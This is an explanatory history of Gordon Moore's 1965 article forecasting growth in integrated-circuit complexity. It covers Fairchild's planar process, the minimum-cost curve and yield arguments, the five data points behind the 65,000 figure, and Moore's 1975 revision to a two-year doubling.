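# Gordon Moore's 1965 article "Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits"

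## What did Moore write in 1965, and why?

*Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* is a four-page article by Gordon Moore, an American chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker in California. The trade magazine *Electronics* published it on 19 April 1965. Moore argued that engineers could make electronics much cheaper by putting more parts on each chip. He forecast that the most economical chip, which held about 50 parts in 1965, would hold 65,000 by 1975. People began using the name "Moore's law" about ten years later, and have since applied it to several different claims that all derive from this article.

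An electronic circuit is a set of components joined by conductors so that current flowing through them does a job, such as adding two numbers or amplifying a radio signal. The most important component is the transistor, which in digital equipment works as a switch that uses a small signal to turn a larger current on or off. A resistor limits current, a diode lets it flow one way only, and a capacitor stores charge. In the 1950s manufacturers made and packaged these parts separately, as discrete components, and equipment makers wired them together. In an integrated circuit, or chip, the manufacturer makes the components and wiring together on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Moore called the number of components on a chip its "complexity". He counted every transistor, resistor, diode and capacitor, as he later explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore 1995).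 One of Fairchild's first chips had four transistors and six resistors, so its complexity was ten.

Manufacturers make chips in batches on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon crystal that in 1965 was usually an inch or a little more across. They build many copies of one circuit side by side, then cut the wafer into dies, each with one circuit on it. Some dies fail, perhaps because a speck of dust landed in the wrong place. The share that work is the yield. If a wafer holds 100 dies and 20 work, the yield is 20 per cent, and the cost of the whole wafer is spread over those 20.

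### Moore, Fairchild and the planar process

Moore recalled in a public conversation, transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), that a neighbour's chemistry set got him interested in chemistry at about eleven and that he went on to make nitroglycerin at home. He took a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, and in 1956 he joined the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, though by his own account he knew almost nothing about silicon. The next year he and seven others on Shockley's staff left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. According to Moore (1998), in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology*, he took on the furnaces and the metal contacts there, while other founders grew crystals or built equipment and the physicist Jean Hoerni worked on theory.

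Hoerni came up with the planar process. Workers grow silicon dioxide on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive film, shine light on the film through a patterned mask, and etch holes in the oxide according to the pattern. In a hot furnace, impurity atoms then soak into the silicon through the holes and change how it conducts. A second round with a smaller hole adds another layer, a third opens places for contacts, and a fourth shapes an aluminium film into the contacts.

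Fairchild already used much of this technology to make its earlier transistors. Hoerni changed the process by leaving the oxide in place at the end, although the accepted view was that it was dirty and had to be removed. The oxide then covered the transistor's junctions, the sensitive boundaries between differently treated regions of silicon. In the earlier transistors the junctions were exposed, and a loose particle inside the package could disrupt them. Fairchild's engineers found that they could trigger the fault by tapping the package with a pencil.

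Robert Noyce, another of the founders, saw that the oxide could also serve as an insulator. Aluminium strips could run across it to connect components, and extra junctions could keep neighbouring components electrically apart, so the process that made a single transistor could make a whole circuit. When Noyce became general manager in 1959, Moore succeeded him as head of research and development and took over the difficult job of making the idea work. To isolate the transistors on the first chips, Moore's staff let boron soak into thin wafers from both sides for 24 hours, until it met in the middle. The historian David Brock, writing in the Computer History Museum's *CORE 2015* (2015), calls the technique chemical printing. The comparison is apt because a printer needs no more passes of the press for a full page than for a single line.

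### The market in 1964 and 1965

Fairchild began selling its first family of chips, Micrologic, in 1961. Moore wrote that these five simple logic circuits were expensive and performed no better than conventional circuits. Their advantage was their small size, and most of the first customers were military contractors.

The United States government bought all $4 million worth of chips that the industry shipped in 1962, according to figures on the website History of Computer Communications. Its share fell to 94 per cent in 1963, 85 per cent in 1964 and 72 per cent in 1965, when shipments reached $79 million. The guidance computers for the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman nuclear missile drove the early demand. By these figures, other customers bought about $6 million worth in 1964 and $22 million worth in 1965, so Moore was writing just as a civilian market began to appear.

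Price had held that market back. In November 1965, Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many early chips had cost over $100, though by then an industrial buyer could get a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one binary digit, for a dollar. It is less clear how chips compared in cost with discrete components when Moore wrote his article. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that a chip cost significantly more than the same circuit made of individual parts, too much for commercial systems. Yet according to Brock, Fairchild could make a simple digital chip for less than the equivalent set of parts starting in 1963. Both can be true, because Moore was describing the prices customers faced and Brock was describing Fairchild's own costs. Moore's recollection is harder to reconcile with his 1965 article, where he wrote that most commercial computer companies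 already had machines with chips in design or early production, and that these machines cost less than conventional ones. Perhaps a machine could be cheaper even when its chips were not, because the maker had fewer parts to mount and wire. Moore may also have had a reason to present chips favorably in 1965, since he was a chip maker addressing possible customers.

Those customers had objections besides price. Many engineers wanted to keep designing their own circuits and thought the semiconductor industry should just sell them transistors and diodes. They worried about reliability, because nobody could measure each transistor and resistor separately once they were all on one chip. Chips also performed somewhat worse than circuits made of individual components. Critics also argued that too few chips would work, as Moore explained in 2006. Manufacturers were making transistors at yields of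 10 to 20 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, the chance that all eight transistors in a circuit work is 0.2 to the eighth power, or less than three in a million. This calculation wrongly assumes that each transistor fails independently of its neighbours.

### A panel, a talk and a draft

Others in the industry also made predictions. In 1964 executives from six companies, including Noyce of Fairchild, discussed the future of chips at the New York convention of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The institute's magazine printed an edited version that June as *Integrated circuits* (1964), by Haggerty, Hogan and colleagues. Moore remembered three of the forecasts 40 years later. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. A logic gate is a small circuit that performs one elementary logical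 operation. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a wafer. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a fully processed wafer to cost $10.

At the time, Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous. Moore's laboratory was struggling to produce a handful of gates. Westinghouse was making an array with about 1,200 gates per square inch, and Knowles was asking for more than 250 times that density on a one-inch wafer.

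In the 2006 chapter, Moore combined the three figures. At Knowles's 250,000 gates per wafer, Haggerty's 750 million gates would need only 3,000 wafers. At Hogan's $10 per wafer, the entire industry's manufacturing cost for a year would have been $30,000. Haggerty's figure turned out to be far too low. The industry did reach Knowles's figure, and Hogan's was also close after allowing for inflation and comparing cost by area, since later wafers were much larger.

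Moore presented his own extrapolation on 2 December 1964, in a talk to the San Francisco section of the Electrochemical Society (ECS), a scientific society he had belonged to since 1957. In *Moore's Law*, ECS calls this the first public statement that the number of transistors per chip would double every two years. The two-year interval must be a mistake, because Moore was still forecasting a yearly doubling the following April. It is unclear whether he gave any rate in the talk. In the lines of the abstract that ECS quotes, he promised to extrapolate chip technology into the future and to indicate the extent of the coming "revolution of electronics", but gave no rate.

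The request from *Electronics* came around this time. The magazine was marking its 35th year and, according to a later Associated Press account, asked a handful of experts to write about their vision of the future. Moore recalled being asked to write about the semiconductor components industry over the next ten years, to 1975. The 1975 date therefore came from the magazine's assignment, not from anything in the technology.

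Moore's draft ran to 19 pages under a plainer title, "The Future of Integrated Electronics". The Computer History Museum gives two dates for it. Its online history, Computer History Museum's *1965*, lists the draft as an internal Fairchild publication of 1964, but its catalogue entry for Moore's *The future of integrated electronics* (1965) gives 1965, as does the Chip History website with its page images of the draft. Moore wrote in 2006 that he was working on the paper in 1964, and he told ECS that the December talk fell "right around the time I was writing the article". Most likely he was writing by late 1964 and the catalogue date is the year of publication, though he may well have finished the draft in early 1965. Although the draft is listed as internal, Moore probably had the magazine's readers in mind from the start, because he set out to cover "perhaps the next ten years", the span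 the magazine had asked for.

The article appeared on pages 114 to 117, under the heading "The experts look ahead". The next expert's article, by a NASA official, begins at the bottom of Moore's last page.

### The article from start to finish

Moore opened with the sentence "The future of integrated electronics is the future of electronics itself." He predicted that chips would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and personal portable communications equipment. The electronic wristwatch, he added, needed only a display. Moore gave these lines, which people now quote as prophecy, one short paragraph, then said that the biggest potential lay in large systems. Chips would switch telephone calls and separate the channels on a shared line. Computers would have memory distributed throughout the machine instead of in one central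 unit, and machines like those of 1965 would become cheaper to build.

Moore used "integrated electronics" to mean every technique for supplying a complete electronic function as one indivisible unit, including thin-film circuits as well as silicon chips. He expected semiconductor chips to prevail in most uses, usually made of silicon because it was cheap and abundant and manufacturers already knew how to work with it and its oxide. He wrote that new military systems could hardly do without chips, and that the Apollo programme had shown that a complete circuit could be as reliable as the best single transistor.

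Moore makes his forecast in three paragraphs under the heading "Costs and curves". He argued that at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. That number had been doubling roughly every year. If it kept doubling for another ten years, it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He was more confident about the near term than about the whole decade, over which he called the rate "a bit more uncertain", but he saw no reason for it to change much.

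Much of the rest of the article argues that 65,000 components on a chip is feasible. Moore began with the space they would need. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 500 along an inch and a quarter of a million in a square inch. At that density, which existing optical methods could achieve, 65,000 components would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no physical barrier to making every die work, and he answered the critics' eighth-power argument by writing that ordinary chips already had yields comparable with those of single transistors. He conceded that a standard computer shrunk to the volume of its components would glow from the heat. But a chip is flat, so every source of heat is close to a cooling surface, and smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area.

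Moore was satisfied that such chips were possible, and he next asked when they should be built. A large chip takes a lot of design work, so its maker would have to spread that cost over many identical copies or find ways to automate the design. Moore allowed that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller chips in separate packages. He closed with linear circuits, such as amplifiers, whose output varies smoothly with the input. He expected chips to change these less than digital equipment, because linear circuits often need large capacitors and inductors (coils that store energy in a magnetic field), which take up more volume than a flat chip has.

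### Moore's purpose

Moore gave much the same account of his motive whenever he discussed the article. In 2006 he wrote that its main message was that chips would be "the route to significantly cheaper products". In the 2005 conversation he said people thought only the military could afford chips, and he wanted to show that chips would become the way to make inexpensive electronics in general, "not just tiny low-power stuff". The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) recounts Moore giving its writer the same explanation.

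All of these are recollections from decades later, when cheap chips had made Moore famous, and hindsight could have simplified them. But the 1965 article supports them. The summary printed under its title begins with falling unit cost, and Moore named lower costs and simpler design as the principal advantages of integration. According to the biographical note in the museum's catalogue, the prediction was also originally meant to interest customers in more complex Fairchild chips. Moore used the number 65,000 to make the case vivid, and in 2005 he said, "I never had any idea it was going to be at all precise."

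## Why was there a cheapest number of components per chip?

The first of the article's two graphs plots the cost per component against the number of components on a chip, with curves for 1962, 1965 and 1970. Each curve falls to a lowest point and then rises. Moore expected the lowest point to be at 65,000 components in 1975. That number therefore describes the most economical chip, which may have fewer components than engineers can fit on one.

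The cost per component falls at first because every circuit needs a piece of silicon and a package, whether it has two components or twenty. For simple circuits, Moore wrote, the cost per component is "nearly inversely proportional" to the number of components. If a packaged circuit costs a dollar to make, ten components cost ten cents each and twenty cost five. But a larger circuit is more likely to have a defect, so fewer circuits work, which raises the cost of each working one. At some point the extra failures cost more than the maker saves by spreading the cost of the silicon and package over more components, and the cost per component starts to rise.

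As manufacturing improved, the cheapest number of components per chip rose and the cost of each component fell. In his 1995 lecture, Moore put the cheapest number in 1962 at about ten. The article gives 50 for 1965 and about 1,000 for 1970, when he expected each component to cost a tenth as much as in 1965. The 1970 figure depended on makers being able to produce such circuits "in moderate quantities".

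These curves are Moore's estimates, and he published no measurements to support them. The graph shows relative manufacturing costs, not dollars, and those costs could differ greatly from what customers paid. Moore recalled in *No Exponential is Forever*, a 2003 talk, that Noyce won over reluctant customers by selling them a chip for less than the separate parts would cost. That price was also well below what Fairchild spent to make the chip.

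### A model of the curve

A short formula reproduces the shape of the curve. It is an illustration and does not come from Moore. Suppose a maker spends K on each circuit, whether or not it works, and a circuit with N components works with probability e^(−N/N₀), where e is about 2.718. N₀ measures how clean the process is: a circuit with N₀ components has, on average, one fatal defect. To get one working circuit, the maker has to produce e^(N/N₀) of them. Dividing the cost of all those circuits by N gives the cost per working component:

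c(N) = K · e^(N/N₀) / N

To find the minimum, take the logarithm, which is ln K + N/N₀ − ln N. Its slope is 1/N₀ − 1/N. The slope is negative when N is less than N₀, zero when they are equal and positive beyond that. The cheapest circuit therefore has exactly N₀ components, each component costs eK/N₀, and 1/e of the circuits work, or 37 per cent. Setting N₀ to 50, Moore's figure for 1965, gives these values:

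| Components on the chip | Yield | Cost per component (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2.2 |
| 25 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 250 | 0.7% | 10.9 |

A chip with a fifth of the ideal number of components costs about twice as much per component as one with the ideal number, while a chip with five times the ideal number costs eleven times as much. Because costs rose so quickly beyond the minimum, Moore reasoned that the most complex chip on the market at any time would not be much more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component.

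Moore's figures for 1970 imply, though he did not say so, that the circuit with the lowest cost per component would cost twice as much in total as in 1965. It would have twenty times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost. In the model, K doubles while N₀ rises from 50 to 1,000. A customer who still wanted only 50 components in 1970 would pay about 23 per cent less than in 1965, compared with a saving of 90 per cent per component on the larger chip. The model understates the saving on the small circuit, because a maker could put it on a smaller and cheaper die. Still, most of the saving comes from using bigger circuits, which is why Moore wanted engineers to cram more components onto each chip.

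The model also oversimplifies packaging. Makers test circuits while they are still on the wafer and package only those that pass. If a maker spends S on silicon for every circuit and P on a package for each good one, the cost per component is (P + S · e^(N/N₀)) / N. Expensive packaging therefore makes it worthwhile to build larger chips, even though more of them fail. If P is ten times S, the minimum moves to about 2.2 times N₀, where only 12 per cent of circuits work.

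Moore had already made the cost argument in 1963, in a chapter for Edward Keonjian's book *Microelectronics*, but gave no rate of growth. *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits* (Murphy, 1964), written at AT&T's research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, derived a minimum cost mathematically. It came out in December 1964, the month of Moore's talk in San Francisco. The paper allowed for defects being more common on some chips than on others, and for changes in assembly cost and component density. Murphy found that the best chip size depended mainly on the number of small defects in a given area. He calculated that, with the technology of the day, chips could cut costs tenfold compared with discrete transistors. The idea of a cheapest size was therefore already in print when Moore's 1965 article added a forecast of how fast that size would grow.

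### The yield objection

The critics who expected yields to fall almost to zero were reasoning from transistors made one at a time. Moore recalled that a wafer in 1959 held about 200 transistors, and with luck 10 per cent of them were good. Even if 20 per cent were good, the critics' calculation for a circuit of eight transistors gave a yield of 0.2⁸, or about one working circuit in 390,000. Managers at Bell Labs raised the same objection.

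The calculation is far too pessimistic. For a chip with 50 components, each as likely to fail as a transistor, it gives odds of about one in 10³⁵ that every component works, so nobody could ever have made such a chip. Yet according to Moore, Fairchild had a chip with about 60 components in its laboratory by 1965. Some of those components were probably resistors, which may have been easier to make than transistors, but that could hardly explain so large a discrepancy.

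Chris Mack, a specialist in lithography (the printing of patterns on chips), explains the mistake in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. A defect the size of a transistor can destroy two transistors that sit close together, so the second adds little to the risk of failure. Mack writes that a chip with eight transistors turned out to have about the same yield as eight transistors made separately.

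This works well for large flaws and for flaws that occur in clusters. It works less well for tiny holes scattered at random, because a chip with twice the area will have about twice as many of them. Charts that Moore later drew at Intel, which he and Noyce founded in 1968, show how much area mattered, and Hoff (2016) describes their implications in *Notes on Moore's Law*. If a wafer has room for 200 chips and 10 per cent of them work, it produces 20 good chips. If the area of each chip is doubled, fewer than 100 fit on the wafer and the yield drops to nearly 1 per cent (10 per cent squared), which leaves about one good chip. A chip with twice the circuitry can therefore cost more than twenty times as much.

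The critics were close to right that probabilities multiply, but they should have multiplied them per unit of area instead of per transistor. They treated each transistor on a chip as though it needed as much silicon as a transistor sold on its own. Noyce had told the 1964 panel that the silicon in a typical 12-transistor circuit could be smaller than the silicon in a single 2N1613, a common type of transistor. If the two pieces are about the same size, defects should ruin about the same share of circuits as of single transistors. That agrees with Moore's statement in the article that ordinary chips and single transistors had comparable yields.

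### Could a chip hold 65,000 components?

To fit 65,000 components into a quarter of a square inch, Moore allotted each one a square two mils (thousandths of an inch) on a side. He wrote that such a square could hold a high-performance transistor, several thousand ohms of resistance or a few diodes. These dimensions left no space between components for wiring. Moore thought that was realistic because engineers were already working on ways to stack the wiring above the components, in layers separated by insulating films.

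The arithmetic is sound, but a die that large makes yield far more important. A one-inch wafer has room for only one such square die, so a single fatal defect in it would leave the maker with nothing to sell from that wafer. Under a wide range of assumptions, Murphy put the cheapest die at roughly 20 to 60 mils on a side, which would hold between 100 and 900 components at Moore's spacing. A die for 65,000 components has about 70 times the area of the largest of these. To make it the cheapest choice, manufacturers would have had to cut the number of defects per square inch by a factor of roughly 70, or make the components smaller.

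Moore argued that nothing in physics prevented chip makers from raising their yields, the share of chips that work. Thermodynamic equilibrium often limits the yield of a chemical reaction, but he saw no comparable limit for chips and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed". He said chip makers were not making that effort because packages cost so much more than the silicon inside them that better yields would save little.

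That explanation fits small chips better than chips at the minimum of Moore's cost curve, where the added cost of failures cancels the benefit of adding components. In the example with a package ten times as expensive as the silicon, the maker at the minimum spends 8.6S on silicon for each working circuit, nearly as much as the 10S for the package, and so has good reason to improve yields. Perhaps Moore was thinking of the simple circuits that made up most of production in 1965.

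Moore had better grounds for his confidence in engineering. When Fairchild began making planar transistors, pinholes in the oxide kept yields very low. As Moore described in his 1998 memoir, the company raised them to the level of its older transistors by removing dust and particles from the process. Wafers had improved too. Around 1959, Moore had shown that yields fell to zero on wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch because the silicon was so poor. By 1965, makers were using wafers an inch or more across.

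The later record supports Moore on the physics, though raising yields took much longer than a reader of the article might have guessed. Hoff recounts that manufacturers sealed off their production rooms, dressed workers in lint-free clothing and blew filtered air smoothly down from the ceiling. They also stopped pressing the patterned mask against the wafer, which had damaged the mask and created new defects, and projected the pattern instead. Even so, IEEE Spectrum puts typical yields at around 20 per cent in the 1970s and 80 to 90 per cent by 2015. Moore told Engineer Live that yields had come "amazingly close" to 100 per cent, and that he kept in his office the first Intel wafer without a single failure.

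Moore argued that heat could escape through a chip's flat surface. He also argued that fitting a whole function into a small area would reduce the heat produced, because much of a circuit's power goes into charging and discharging its wires, and the wires would be shorter. He gave no figures in watts, so readers in 1965 could not check whether 65,000 components would stay cool enough.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published a rule that quantified Moore's claim about shrinking circuits. According to Hoff's summary, reducing every dimension to a fifth puts 25 times as many circuits on the same silicon, and each runs five times as fast on a twenty-fifth of the power. The power per unit area therefore stays the same, as Moore had written. The rule broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors became so small that they leaked current even when switched off and engineers could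 no longer keep lowering the voltage as before. In 2003 Moore compared the power of a processor to that of a fairly bright light bulb and said, "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop." Moore was right about the chips his article considered, which had only tens of thousands of components, while the processors of the early 2000s had millions of transistors.

Moore allowed that several smaller chips might cost less than one chip with 65,000 components, and nothing above shows otherwise. On the cost curve with N₀ at 50, one chip of 200 components costs about five times as much as four chips of 50, before counting the cost of connecting the four. Murphy had similarly concluded that when a system needs more components in one package than the best single chip can hold, several small chips wired together were better than one large chip.

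But packages and connections cost money too, so a designer could also make the chips too small. Hoff faced this tradeoff when he planned Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004. He aimed for about 2,000 transistors because a more ambitious design might have been too expensive to make.

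## How did five data points lead to 65,000, and was the forecast right?

The figure of 65,000 comes from the article's second graph, which uses five points to plot the number of components on a chip from 1959 to 1965. The points lie close to a straight line that represents a doubling every year, and Moore extended that line to 1975. When he updated the graph in 1975, the most complex chip on it had about 32,000 components, about half his forecast.

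### The five devices

Moore did not say in 1965 which devices the points represented, and historians were still asking decades later. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum who had worked at Fairchild in the 1960s, identified the devices by matching a photograph with a sheet of notepaper, as he describes in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore’s Law Artifacts* (2019).

In 1967 Moore asked Harry Sello, who worked in his laboratory, to prepare slides for a talk on the growth of chips. Sello told Laws that he had photographed seven devices. One was the first planar transistor, and the others were the chips with the lowest cost per component in each year from 1962 to 1967. Forty years later he could identify only a couple of them. After Sello died in 2017, his wife found a sheet of Moore's notepaper with a rough sketch of seven rectangles and some numbers in Moore's handwriting. Laws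 recognized several of the numbers as Fairchild part numbers and realized that the rectangles were laid out like the devices in the photograph. With help from Bob McConnell, another Fairchild veteran, he counted the components in the devices, mostly from circuit diagrams in old data sheets.

EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* lists the resulting counts and describes each chip. The device for 1963 is uncertain, so the table uses Laws's choice. It also compares the counts with an exact yearly doubling from one component in 1959.

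| Year | Device | Components | Exact doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | First planar transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Type G logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Probably the Type S half-shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | 945 flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | 958 decade counter | 58 | 64 |

Four of the devices in the photograph match the points on Moore's graph, but the third is a Type R flip-flop with 33 components, nearly as many as the 1964 chip. Moore's point for 1963 corresponds to about 18. Laws thinks the best candidate for that point is the Type S, which had ten transistors and eight resistors. Perhaps Sello could not find one in 1967 and photographed a Type R instead. Laws also says Moore may have picked the Type R for the talk to show how finer patterns shrink a die, since the note has "Coarse" in the third rectangle and "fine" in the fourth.

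The evidence is circumstantial, because Sello took the photograph two years after the article appeared. But four counts would be unlikely to match the graph if Moore had used other chips.

Sources also disagree about two smaller details of the early points. EEJournal names the 1959 device as the 2N697, a transistor that Fairchild made by its older mesa process. Moore, the better authority here, said in his 1995 lecture that it was the first planar transistor, which he had designed himself. He also said the first chip on the graph had ten components, while Laws counted seven.

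The 1965 chip was not yet on sale, but Moore wrote in 2006 that Fairchild had been about to introduce it. It counted from zero to nine, which made it useful for driving the glowing numerals on electronic instruments. The Computer History Museum dates the five devices in Moore's draft to between 1959 and 1964, so Fairchild may have had a working version of the chip by late 1964.

### Extending the line

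The vertical axis of the graph shows the base-2 logarithm of the number of components, which is the number of doublings needed to reach that number from one. For example, 8 components appear at 3 and 64 at 6. A number that doubles every year rises by one each year on this scale, forming a straight line. Moore's line starts at 0 in 1959, reaches 6 in 1965, and reaches 16 in 1975. That corresponds to 2¹⁶, or 65,536 components, which he gave as 65,000.

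Moore admitted in 2006 that this "rather obscure" scale made it hard to see that he was going from sixty components to sixty thousand. On an ordinary scale, if the point for 1965 were a millimetre above the axis, the point for 1975 would be more than a metre above it. In 2015 he told an interviewer that he had thought the extrapolation "was pretty wild", according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*.

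The article also forecast about 1,000 components in 1970, but the line passes through 2,048 that year. Growing from 50 components in 1965 to 1,000 in 1970 requires doubling about every 14 months, and reaching 65,000 by 1975 then requires doubling every ten months. Moore wrote that the rate might increase in the short term, but under these forecasts it would slow first and speed up later. The mismatch probably arose because he took the 1,000 from "a plot of costs" and the 65,000 from the line through the five devices, and did not reconcile them.

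The result also depends on the starting point. Ten doublings from 50, his stated minimum for 1965, give about 51,000. Ten doublings from 58, the number of components on the chip, give 59,000. Only 64, the line's value for 1965, leads to 65,000.

### How much could five points support?

Moore gave no margin of error for 1975, but Laws's counts allow an estimate. The calculation here is neither man's. A least-squares fit, the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points, gives 1.00 doublings a year on the base-2 scale and about 64,000 components in 1975. No point is more than a fifth of a doubling from the line. If growth continued along a straight line with random scatter of the same size, the 95 per cent prediction range for a chip in 1975 would be roughly 21,000 to 200,000, or a factor of three each way.

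This range is so narrow only because the data include the 1959 transistor, which doubles the number of years they cover. Without it, the fit gives almost the same rate and 68,000 components in 1975, but the range widens to a factor of about 29 each way, from roughly 2,400 to 2 million. Neither range allows for the possibility that the trend would change, which was the main risk in forecasting ten years ahead.

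The transistor's place on the graph is open to question, because any transistor counts as one component, whatever year it came out. Moore started with the planar transistor because chips used the same process. If he had started with the 2N697, which Fairchild was already advertising in August 1958, the fit would have given only about 20,000 components in 1975. Moving the unreleased 1965 chip to 1966 has the same effect. But a line through the four chips alone runs back to almost exactly one component in 1959, so his choice of transistor did not distort the trend.

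Whether growth appears to have been slowing depends on the count for 1962. With Laws's count of seven components, the number grew by a factor of 2.6 from 1962 to 1963, then 1.9, then 1.7. If it had kept growing by a factor of 1.7 a year, the 1975 chip would have had about 12,000 components. With Moore's count of ten for 1962, the factors are 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7, which is fairly steady.

All five devices came from Fairchild, so the line could have reflected one company's product plans rather than the state of the industry. Competition makes this less likely, because a chip maker that fell far behind would have lost customers. The 1964 chip, for example, belonged to a family that Fairchild developed in response to a rival line from Signetics, which former Fairchild engineers had founded. Still, Moore plotted no other company's chips, so readers could not tell whether Fairchild's were the most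 complex.

I would put more weight on a different problem, which is that the points and the forecast measure different things.

The forecast is about the chip with the lowest cost per component, but the data points are counts of components on real chips. Moore justified using them by arguing that costs rise steeply beyond the minimum, so the most complex chip should be close to the one with the lowest cost per component. This works well for 1965. In the simple cost model with a minimum at 50 components, a chip with 58 costs only about 1 per cent more per component. But the curve is shallow near the minimum, and a chip with half or twice the ideal number costs only 20 to 40 per cent more per component. Makers could easily have sold such chips, so the most complex chip shows where the minimum was only to within about a factor of two.

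### The result in 1975

Moore checked the forecast at an engineering conference in 1975, by which time he was at Intel. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year since the first chips. The most complex device on his new graph was a memory that held 16,384 bits. It was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which stores information as small packets of electric charge and passes them from one electrode to the next. Moore counted two components per bit, for a total of about 32,000. (In 2006 he remembered the chip as holding 32 kilobits, perhaps because he was thinking of the number of components.)

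The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two, or one doubling out of sixteen. The number of components had grown about 565-fold since the 58-component chip of 1965, doubling every 13 months instead of every 12. That is very close for a forecast of thousandfold growth, and 32,000 is well within the range from the five-point fit. If Moore had counted one component per bit, though, the chip would have been two doublings short of the forecast and just outside the range.

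The check also left out cost. Moore compared his line with the most complex chips on the market, but he did not show that the CCD memory had the lowest cost per component in 1975. The CCD is a poor stand-in for the cheapest chip, since Intel never introduced another CCD memory after its first. Moore showed that component counts on the most complex chips grew about as fast as he had expected, but he did not show this for the cheapest chips.

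### The missing years

When Moore redrew the graph in the 1970s, he plotted no chips between 1965 and 1968. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?* (1979), he explained that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. His line followed the most complex chips available, and most new chips fell well below it.

Manufacturers could make bigger chips in those years but struggled to think of ones that enough people would buy. As engineers divided a computer into larger blocks, each block needed more external connections than the packages of the time could provide. The blocks also became so specialized that a customer might need only a few of each. Moore remembered discussions about how to design, make and test several hundred new types of chip every week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100. He had raised the problem of design cost in the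 1965 article but did not allow for it in the forecast.

Calculators and memory chips got the industry out of this difficulty. A calculator needed only about four chips and sold in large enough numbers to pay for their design. Memory was useful in almost any computer, and circuits on the chip could select the right bit, which kept the number of connections down.

Sello's photograph, however, includes chips from 1966 and 1967 with 125 and about 264 components, very close to the 128 and 256 on Moore's line. So Moore apparently had examples for his 1967 talk that he did not use in the 1970s. The 1967 chip was a gate array, a standard block of 32 gates that the maker wired differently for each customer. In 1979 Moore mentioned this approach as one of several attempts to solve the design problem, and wrote that such efforts were generally unsuccessful. He may have left the chip out for that reason,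 but this would not explain why he also left out the 1966 chip, an ordinary shift register.

The gap weakens the claim of a steady doubling every year, because Moore left out the years when products lagged, which made progress look smoother than it had been. The comparison for 1975 is unaffected, since the number of components on the CCD memory doesn't depend on what happened in between.

### Why Moore changed the rate

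In the 1975 paper Moore also asked where the growth had come from. He compared the CCD memory with the 1959 transistor and separated the increase into three factors, which multiply together:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20 times | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 times | 5.0 |
| Denser design | about 100 times | 6.6 |

Chipmakers could use larger dies because they had reduced defects. Finer lines helped because the area of a component shrinks with the square of its dimensions. The first chips had lines about 25 micrometres wide, and the CCD memory had lines of 5 micrometres, which by itself would allow 25 times as many components in the same area. Moore's higher figure of 32 comes from a trend line that also accounts for the spaces between lines.

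Together these two factors explain a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness". Early chips had used much of their surface for wiring and for keeping components electrically apart, and engineers had eliminated most of that wasted space. They had also adopted metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, which fit together more tightly.

The factor of 100 is probably too high. Moore got it by dividing the 65,000-fold growth on his line by 640, but the actual chip had only 32,000 components. Dividing 32,000 by 640 gives a factor of about 50. Denser design was still a large part of the growth, but not clearly the largest.

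The industry had also made components smaller and packed them more tightly, so it didn't need the large die Moore had pictured in 1965, with 65,000 components of the size then in use spread over a quarter of a square inch. In 1975 he expected the largest dies to reach only 0.09 square inches by 1980.

Moore saw no reason for dies to stop growing or for lines to stop getting finer. But he thought denser design might contribute another factor of four at most, because the components in a CCD memory already sat side by side, with no contacts inside the array and almost no wasted space. Once that gain was used up, growth would depend on larger dies and finer lines. He forecast that by the end of the decade the number of components would double about every two years instead of every year.

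The two-year doubling period was rounded. In 1995 Moore explained that die size and finer lines had accounted for about 60 per cent of the progress, but he had called it half because he did not trust the data enough to be more precise. If both had continued at the rates in his 1975 paper, the number of components would have doubled about every 21 months.

He did not expect the change until about 1980 because he knew that Intel was almost ready to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was working on another four times larger than that. Those chips would have kept the yearly doubling going for a while. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles, a form of radiation given off by the packaging material, could destroy the charge that represented a bit. Other memory chips had the same problem, but CCDs were especially sensitive to it, and Intel never brought the larger ones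 to market.

Without them, growth slowed immediately. Starting from 32,000 components in 1975, doubling every year for five years and then every two years for another five would have led to about 6 million by 1985, rather than the 1 million or so that comes from doubling every two years throughout. In January 1979 Moore still wrote that he expected the slope to change "at about the present time". In 1995 he put the change at 1975 and redrew his forecast from there, using only the growth from larger dies and finer lines. The new forecast came very close to what the industry had achieved.

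## How did the article become "Moore's law"?

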